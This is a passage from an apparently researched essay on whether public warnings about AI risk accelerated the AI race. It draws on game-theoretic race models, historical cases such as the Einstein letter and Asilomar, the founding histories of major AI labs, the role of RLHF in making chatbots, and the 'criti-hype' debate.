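Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. For *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
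|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row, but this is not quite a general rule. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

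The model doesn't include time, so although it suggests that a founder drawn into the race by a warning may have made it more dangerous, it can't be used to estimate how many months that founder cut from the race. Warnings could also help. Enmity (*e*) measures how bad it is to lose compared with how bad a disaster is, so a warning that makes disaster look worse lowers *e*. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

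*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

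The University of Chicago model also distinguishes between the speed of AI development and its danger, which critics of the warnings tend to conflate. In the model, giving every firm more money always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of disaster because they spend some of the money on safety. If warnings attracted investment, they probably sped AI up, but whether they also made it more dangerous would depend partly on how many firms were competing.

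This work has mixed implications for a founder who wants to make AI safer by starting another lab. An extra competitor pushes the others to hurry, whatever its founder intended. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing while the firm is competing with those rivals for customers and investors.

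Gan, too, finds that more labs make each lab race harder. In Gan's example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Gan assumed the 18 months, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition to match it, so the example does not estimate how fast any real lab is going. It suggests that a race could shorten this period by years if those assumptions are right.

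### Better-informed racers

Warnings about AI often include information about how close it is. When Hinton shortened his forecast for machines smarter than people, he warned the public but also gave the labs information about their own chances. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to the state of complete ignorance in their model, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. In the model, learning more increases the danger. The leading team chooses a safety level proportional to its lead over the runner-up, so teams that discover they are nearly tied both take large risks.

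Later work suggests this is a special case. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revealing what rivals can do leads them to cut corners if they learn they are close, but to compete less if they learn they are far apart. The first effect dominated in Armstrong and colleagues' model partly because they assumed that even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

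Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to want rivals to know about each other. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and never see how the others respond, so this problem cannot arise. Real labs release models every few months and can respond to each other, which seems to me a reason to trust Fudenberg and Koh's newer result more on this point.

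Sharing discoveries is also different from revealing who is ahead. Gan calculates that if every lab published all its findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none could get ahead. No real lab does this, and published findings would also help labs in other countries.

There is much less evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race and their opponent's behavior influenced how much risk they took. Those findings came from analyses that were not planned in advance, and the players risked harm only to themselves. They still hint that being behind may matter more than the size of the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical paper, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that a laggard will hold off using a risky technology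 until it has caught up, if its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable.

### When rivals do not believe the warning

All this assumes that labs take warnings at face value. But a lab has reason to doubt a competitor's call for caution, since the competitor would gain if the lab slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines this problem. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting dangers, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence.

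When two competing labs fear falling behind, both demand very strong evidence before acting, so even a compelling warning may not produce a joint response. If a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival has reason to trust all of that evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

Listeners may doubt the danger more than the power, though, because they can test whether AI is powerful by using it but can't test the claim that a future system will kill everyone. Suppose someone warns that both *V* and *D* have doubled. In the two-lab game, a listener who believes the full increase in *V* but only a fifth of the increase in *D* ends up with *V* = 200 and *D* = 600. Going fast is now that listener's best choice whatever the rival does, although the warning would have changed nothing if the listener had fully believed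 it.

This seems to me the most plausible way for an honest warning to backfire. It only requires the audience to find the good news easier to believe than the bad. They don't have to want a disaster, or even be careless about one.

### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible and cited signs of German interest. The United States later built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, so this looks like a clear case of a warning that produced the thing it warned about.

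Szilard and Einstein asked the government to keep in touch with physicists and help speed up their research, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They were not trying to prevent a bomb. The American effort grew after their letter because they had asked for it to grow, so its growth was not a perverse effect.

The letter did not work quickly, either. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it had little money and achieved little. The large effort began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. On this reading, news that the bomb could be built did more to speed up the work than news that it was dangerous.

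The Manhattan Project also shows that a danger to everyone may count for little once a race is under way. Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the work continued. It also continued after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by then the project had a large budget, thousands of staff and a war with Japan to help win.

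The 1939 letter differs from the AI warnings mostly in its request and its audience. Szilard and Einstein wrote privately to President Roosevelt, who could pay for a program, and the danger they described was a weapon in an enemy's hands. The pause letter addressed the public and asked labs to stop, and the main danger in the extinction statement would also harm whoever built the system. The 1939 letter is much more like the warning that a rival country must not get advanced AI first.

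### Al-Qaeda's memo

The clearest written record of an attention hazard comes from a desktop computer that a looter took in Kabul after an American bombing raid. The Wall Street Journal bought it from him for $1,100, and US officials confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. One file was an April 1999 letter about chemical and biological weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, to its military commander. Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Western officials had caught his interest by repeatedly saying how easily people could make such weapons from simple materials.

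This is good evidence for this subject, because a decision-maker wrote it at the time, to a colleague, and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, also conclude that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's program. They add an older example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began developing its own.

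Even so, the warnings probably did not create the wish to kill large numbers of people. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and al-Qaeda was also interested in nuclear weapons. The group seems to have learned from the warnings which weapons to look into, as Bostrom's account would predict.

The comparison with AI companies is weak because al-Qaeda wanted to cause the harm that the officials described, and AI companies don't want human extinction. To Zawahiri, "this is dangerous" meant "this is powerful." His memo is therefore a fair guide to how a terrorist might react to warnings that AI can help design a pathogen, but not to how Google would react to warnings that AI might escape control. Zawahiri also said that he had not known about the weapons, which nobody could say about AI in 2023.

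### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of leading biologists headed by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the work might create dangerous new microbes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

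In this case, a public warning about a powerful technology led to restraint, at least for a time, and there is no sign that it set off a rush. The warning worked partly because researchers still had little to gain by going ahead. A biologist who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but there was hardly any biotechnology industry. Researchers and the people around them would also have been the first at risk.

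Conditions were much less favorable for a pause on AI in 2023. Berg's group could name the experiments they wanted to postpone, and most of the people doing them depended on public grants, so the funder could enforce the rules. The pause letter asked private companies with paying customers to stop their most valuable work. Its limit on the power of new models was also harder to define than a list of experiments.

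Biologists have paused research again since then, with more disagreement. In 2011 researchers made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the work, and a moratorium on such research followed. Lewis and colleagues recount that governments later lifted most of the moratorium and added new checks on proposed experiments. They also point out that the public dispute revealed to any would-be attacker which research the experts found most frightening.

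## Did fear of AI create the companies that race?

Several AI labs exist partly because their founders or early investors were afraid of AI. This is better documented than any other way in which warnings might have sped up AI development. The evidence includes emails that came out in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, and most of it dates from long before 2023. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous, whatever its founders intended.

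### DeepMind's founders and funders

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In a 2009 lecture, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 and that people might not be able to control it. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby says this lecture caused DeepMind's founding, in an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. But Legg described AI as enormously powerful as well as dangerous, so it isn't clear whether its power or its danger motivated the founding.

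Legg meant to build AI and make it safe at the same time. Shortly before DeepMind started, he suggested online that a parent company should back several promising AGI teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would move to making its design as safe as possible. According to TIME, he often brought up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he valued those who were comfortable with it.

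DeepMind's first big investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. DeepMind's founders met him in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky helped introduce them, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

Thiel does not seem to have invested in DeepMind out of fear. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he would not invest more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. David Gammon, another financier whom Hassabis courted, told Mallaby that AGI was really about finding God's algorithm.

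Jaan Tallinn invested out of fear of AI. He was skeptical about the danger until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky. He then invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care", as he explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He also sat on DeepMind's board.

Jaan Tallinn's money did not get DeepMind started. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. If he had not invested, someone else would probably have bought that 1%. Legg and the introduction to Thiel would have been harder to replace. DeepMind still ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

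### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger. On 25 May he sent Musk the message that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He said he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start a Manhattan Project for AI.

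Musk's worry was more personal. He wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and objected to what he saw as its philosophy of one mind ruling the world. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote that Musk was concerned Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is very high enmity, since Musk thought losing the race to DeepMind would itself be a disaster.

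These emails are close to the evidence needed to test the warning effect, because a founder who had read the warnings wrote down his reasons in private, before the company existed and he had anything to defend. The selection of emails is less trustworthy, because they became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to Musk, and both sides had reasons to leave some out. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't change the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015.

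Bostrom's book argued that a race would erode safety and that developers should collaborate. Altman and Musk accepted that AI was dangerous, but their idea of a rival lab came from two beliefs they added, that nobody could stop AI and that Google couldn't be trusted with it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a retrospective in which Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls the first belief "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and become a major cause of it.

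Despite their fear of AI, the founders soon turned to commerce. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, in an email that OpenAI later published, but OpenAI started as a nonprofit. It faced rivalry immediately. Altman warned his colleagues that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it, so one of the first effects of founding a lab for safety was probably to raise AI researchers' pay.

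The sums were small by later standards. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk puts his own contribution at $38 million, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). Microsoft committed its first $1 billion in 2019. Bill Gates was the last important holdout, and researchers won him over by demonstrating an enlarged version of the language model GPT-2, according to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025).

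In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email came out at the trial, and Willison (2026) reproduces it. Protecting OpenAI's lead is at least as plausible a motive as safety, though a safety campaigner might also want fewer rivals.

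Musk said in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### Labs founded in answer to OpenAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the departure, and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute whom he trusted to represent his worries, instead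 of taking one himself.

This is unusually strong evidence for the weak claim, because a man who had spent years warning about AI invested even though he knew his money might accelerate it. The case also shows how hard it is to assign a motive to a whole company, since some of Anthropic's later investors presumably cared mostly about the return.

The motives behind xAI are harder to document. Musk incorporated it the month he signed the pause letter. He has said he wants an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible, which he regards as a safety measure. But he also told the jury he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding", which it used to create an $800 billion company. Resentment and ambition could explain why he started xAI about as well as fear could.

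Safe Superintelligence also came out of OpenAI. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced it with two partners in June 2024. They said that it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that they would advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever promised this speed even though he almost certainly takes the danger seriously. Mallaby describes him burning an effigy of a malign AI in a fire pit at a retreat with OpenAI's scientists.

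In all these cases the founders feared AI in somebody else's hands. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence had all left OpenAI. A general warning about extinction gives no reason to distrust one lab more than another, but it makes who builds AI seem more important. A person who believes that the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to want someone they trust to build it.

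### How safety research helped to make chatbots usable

People who worried about AI also contributed technical work. The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training an AI on people's judgments about its behavior.

A language model trained only on internet text predicts how a text will continue. If a user asks it a question, it may write four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. To make a chatbot, developers usually start by having people write good answers to sample questions and training the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

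RLHF comes on top of it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They adjust the scores until they predict the choices according to the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

If answers A and B have the same score, the reward model predicts that people will be split evenly between them. It predicts that 73% will prefer A if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher.

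In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot may learn to write strange text that happens to please the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The score that counts is then

*r* − β × ln(*p*<sub>new</sub>/*p*<sub>old</sub>)

where *p*<sub>old</sub> is how likely the model was to give this answer before the last stage, *p*<sub>new</sub> is how likely it is now, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

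The safety case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI but can recognize it when they see it. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues introduced the modern version in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare short clips of its attempts. Christiano and others saw RLHF as a first step toward scalable oversight, or ways to supervise an AI whose work is too difficult for people to check directly.

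To try the method on language, they needed better language models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety there, remembers struggling to get models to follow instructions until the team decided to make the models stronger. Ngo uses this as one of his main examples in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), his second retrospective, where he argues that researchers trying to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. Amodei went on to lead the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally, but Christiano did not criticize it in public.

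The work then led fairly directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Another team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Some safety researchers joined that team because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Irving took the same ideas to DeepMind in 2019. Hassabis doubted that language alone could lead to AGI, and the few people there who worked on language were mostly training characters in virtual worlds. Irving told his new colleagues that they were falling behind, but he could not reveal that OpenAI already had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected the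 method to fail because it seemed too easy, but came to think that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

### Christiano's defense and the replies

Christiano has argued that RLHF did not matter much to ChatGPT's success. He thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good dialogues instead. Ngo doubts this, and refers readers to similar criticism by Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum LessWrong. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo also notes that Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which he says was trained without RLHF, produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

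Neither piece of evidence is decisive. InstructGPT had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so a comparison with plain GPT-3 would credit RLHF with the effect of both. Ngo reads the larger model as one that already had supervised fine-tuning, which would make the test much fairer. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT also compared the stages at the same model size. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the model with supervised fine-tuning, and the model with RLHF. So supervised fine-tuning alone would have produced a useful chatbot, but probably a worse one. No one knows whether a slightly worse ChatGPT would still have reached a million users within a week.

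Christiano's other argument is that early progress can be safer than late progress. If developers hold back, a gap grows between what they could build and what they have built, and someone may later close it suddenly. Safety researchers call this gap an overhang. Suppose a decisive training run costs $1 billion when companies have barely begun to spend. A rich company could then increase its spending tenfold almost overnight. If companies already spend $10 billion on a run, there is less room for a jump. Christiano also thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

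Ngo objects that progress tends to build on itself, so early work lets people do more later. He also noticed that safety researchers who wanted to speed something up kept assuming that something else would limit progress. When one group defends faster algorithms this way, and others defend more investment or public attention, hardly anything is left to limit progress. The last limit people usually pointed to was the supply of chips. But the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown faster every year since 2023, partly to pay for chips, so ChatGPT seems to have loosened that limit too.

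Christiano was at least partly right about public understanding. Hinton changed his mind after watching AI systems improve, and far fewer people would have listened to him in 2023 if they had never used a chatbot. This is a reason to think that the acceleration had a benefit, but not that RLHF had no effect on timing. The overhang argument assumes that RLHF did affect timing.

Ngo says the more ambitious oversight methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never arrived. He thinks someone who cared only about making AI powerful would have done much the same work. But RLHF made chatbots better behaved as well as more useful, and a company that wanted to sell them would have needed some way to do both.

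### What insiders have admitted

In December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman online that he could not remember their ever having met. Two months later Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside respectable discussion. The newsletter Smoking Robot read this as a retort to a critic, which it probably was. The claim about DeepMind fits Yudkowsky's role in the introduction to Thiel. For OpenAI, the written evidence points more toward Bostrom, whose book Altman was recommending in 2015, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky had influenced each other for years.

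Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival because Musk had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation.

Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace made a more considered admission in March 2023. They work at the center of the rationality community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quotes, they wrote that these communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They said they would feel better about a world without the three labs, though they were quite uncertain about this. They also thought the effect on timing had been "quite large", but gave no number there. One reader had understood the estimate to be more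 than a decade, rather than between six months and four years.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, agreed about the influence but thought it was good. He added that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because people take safety seriously only when AI is advancing.

Ngo goes further than Habryka and Pace in naming people and projects. He argues that a community that set out to advance safety faster than capabilities did the opposite, and should lose some trust as a result, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He includes himself in the criticism. When he looked back at an old post criticizing OpenAI, he found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he was afraid of alienating the company.

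Admissions like these carry more weight than an opponent's accusations, since the people making them had good reasons to want the story to be false. But they are not neutral, because believing that their movement caused the AI boom also means believing that it is extremely important, and people often overestimate their own influence on history. Some of Ngo's evidence also comes from his memory or from what friends told him.

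### Would someone else have done it?

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of AI safety researchers at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning. If this small group sped up AI, it was because a few of its members had unusual jobs at the right time.

Much of what those few did would likely have happened without them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind all these language models, in 2017. Alec Radford and Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT, and Ngo does not describe it as a safety project. Google had LaMDA before ChatGPT came out. Two of LaMDA's engineers left because Google would not release it, and their company, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. Companies that make their money from search or advertising also had obvious reasons to want a machine that understands language.

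Although the ingredients were available, Hao concludes that no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to put very large sums into scaling before ChatGPT. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take this up until ChatGPT frightened them, according to Hao. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their managers weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many.

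OpenAI sped up the race, and how much fear contributed to that depends on how much it contributed to OpenAI. Without the fear of Google there might have been no OpenAI in 2015, and without Amodei's push GPT-3 would probably have been smaller or later. But ambition also brought people to OpenAI. According to Hao, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and Altman wanted to make the boldest attempt possible. Both supported the same plan as Amodei.

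Without these labs, it seems likely that the surge would have come a year or more later. A delay of a decade is much harder to believe, because Character.AI had a public chatbot before OpenAI did and computing power was getting cheaper every year. Character.AI is imperfect evidence, though, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had already shown Character.AI's founders and investors what large models could do. The evidence supports a version of the claim between the weak and the strong one, in which worried people probably brought the surge forward by a meaningful amount but didn't make it possible.

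### Is it better if the leaders are worried?

Many people in the safety community accept most of this history and still think it turned out well. If somebody was going to build AGI, they argue, labs whose leaders talk openly about the danger are a safer choice than a hedge fund or an advertising company. Such labs do more safety research than an ordinary company would. Their leaders can also support a slowdown with unusual authority, since nobody can accuse the head of a leading lab of not understanding the technology.

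Some evidence supports this. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns, and Ngo also credits the company for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which the heads of ordinary software companies would have had little reason to sign.

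When the pause letter asked for a sacrifice, however, Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained to Semafor that people who were worried in private avoided acting on it in public. Delaying Claude's release also did little to slow the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

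*Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argues that people should have expected this, because companies and individuals rarely turn down enormous profits and power. A lab's good intentions are therefore weak evidence about what it will do once it has a chance at both. Fowler directs the argument at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early safety research and also gave money to OpenAI. The argument also applies to Tallinn's investments.

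The defense also has a circularity problem. Anthropic's founders say they need to be at the front because otherwise less careful labs will be, but Ngo points out that Amodei's own work at OpenAI helped produce the competition that Anthropic now has to keep up with. This doesn't prove that founding Anthropic was a mistake. OpenAI already existed by 2021, so the useful comparison was between the race with and without Anthropic.

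### Dinner conversations and open letters

Little of this history involves warnings like those that made headlines in 2023. Legg's lecture, Bostrom's book and the early posts on LessWrong were all public, but they reached a small audience, and funding often resulted from a meeting. Yudkowsky spent four hours persuading one rich programmer in 2009, and a year later he helped introduce two founders to one investor. In 2015 Altman needed to persuade only Musk and a few researchers. Hardly anyone was working toward AGI at the time of these conversations, so each person who joined made a noticeable difference.

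By 2023 the three labs were years old, and the people running them had long known the arguments. Musk had already incorporated xAI when the pause letter appeared. Safe Superintelligence is the only one of the five labs founded after that spring's warnings, and Sutskever probably didn't learn about the danger from them, since he had signed the extinction statement himself.

Tallinn's career shows how the two kinds of warning differed in purpose. For more than a decade he had tried to steer AI from the inside by buying shares and getting to know founders. "Plan A failed", he said in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published the pause letter. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone, including Anthropic, could use to train a new model, rather than wanting a more careful lab to win.

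## Do warnings of danger advertise the product?

Since 2023, warnings about AI have spread from the small circles that founded the labs to almost everyone, including people deciding whether to pay for it. Many critics think these warnings are free advertising. If a company's chief executive says its technology could end the world, listeners may conclude that it is extraordinarily powerful and want it.

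### From criti-hype to doom trolling

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the usual name for this kind of argument, "criti-hype", in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI that can't do what its makers claim, defines criti-hype as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around a technology. For example, if a company boasts that its software can read minds, a critic who warns the public about mind-reading software has accepted the boast and repeated it to a new audience.

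The 2024 paper applies this to emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners then shifted attention to the harm the software actually does, such as when employers use it in hiring.

Vinsel was writing about critics. His argument doesn't require companies to frighten anyone on purpose.

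In 2023 other researchers made a similar complaint about the pause letter. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, and four of its authors replied on 31 March. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell accused the letter's backers of fearmongering and AI hype. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they instead wanted regulators to deal with present harms, which come from the people and companies that deploy AI, by requiring transparency and preventing exploitative labor practices.

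Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative about AI that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bender wrote on Twitter that parts of the letter were "unhinged" hype that helped the people building AI to sell it.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) described a different benefit to companies in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*: a company could talk about the dangers of a future product while avoiding hard questions about the one it was selling. When Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licenses for future models and said they were not meant for what existing models could do. The voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies also applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Avoiding those questions could protect sales even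 if the warnings persuaded nobody to buy anything.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes the latest version of the argument and calls the practice "doom trolling". Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, raised the possibility that AI would design its own successors and that people would lose control of it. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compared the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed.

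Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology and try to make everyone else stop, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reproduces his list of possible motives for the warnings, including making the technology look more powerful before the companies sell shares to the public and recruiting engineers who already think this way. He also mentions the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulations that would hold back smaller competitors.

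### Sincerity, truth and sales

Arguments like Newport's tend to combine three accusations: that companies don't believe their warnings, that the warnings are false, and that the warnings increase demand. These are largely independent. A forecaster who warns of a hurricane usually believes the warning and is often right, and hardware stores still sell more plywood because of it. A company could also invent a danger without increasing its sales. Only an effect on demand would support the claim that warnings helped cause the surge.

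Most of the argument has been about whether the people giving the warnings are sincere. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records accusations that Musk warned about AI to win the technical race or to increase his sales. It answers that he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first of these accusations. The donation is some evidence that he was sincere.

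According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger, testifying to Canada's parliament, called the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers had these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thought they were mostly desperate, because they were scared of what they expected to build within a few years and did not believe anyone could stop the race.

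Krueger is right that Legg, Tallinn and Altman all expressed their fears before they had a chatbot to sell. But an old fear can still help sell a product, and a person can hold it sincerely while noticing that it attracts attention. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made roughly this point in 2023, observing that predictions of doom kept Musk in the news and that he might also believe them.

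Newport is less sure about the motive than his dilemma suggests. In PBS's interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that talk of doom might make a company seem more important and help it recruit, but that the main explanation was probably cultural. In his view, people in Silicon Valley have discussed machines replacing humanity for so long that they no longer notice how strange it sounds elsewhere. He doubted that the companies were carrying out a clever plan, partly because they had "terrified the whole country".

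Today's products can't show whether warnings of human extinction are false. Critics who call the warnings false also risk dismissing a real danger because a company would profit from them. Blix and Glimmer are hostile to the AI industry, but in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they argue that calling doom talk advertising is a dangerously inadequate way to understand what is going on. They point to people losing visas because an AI tool flagged something they said.

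### How a warning could increase demand

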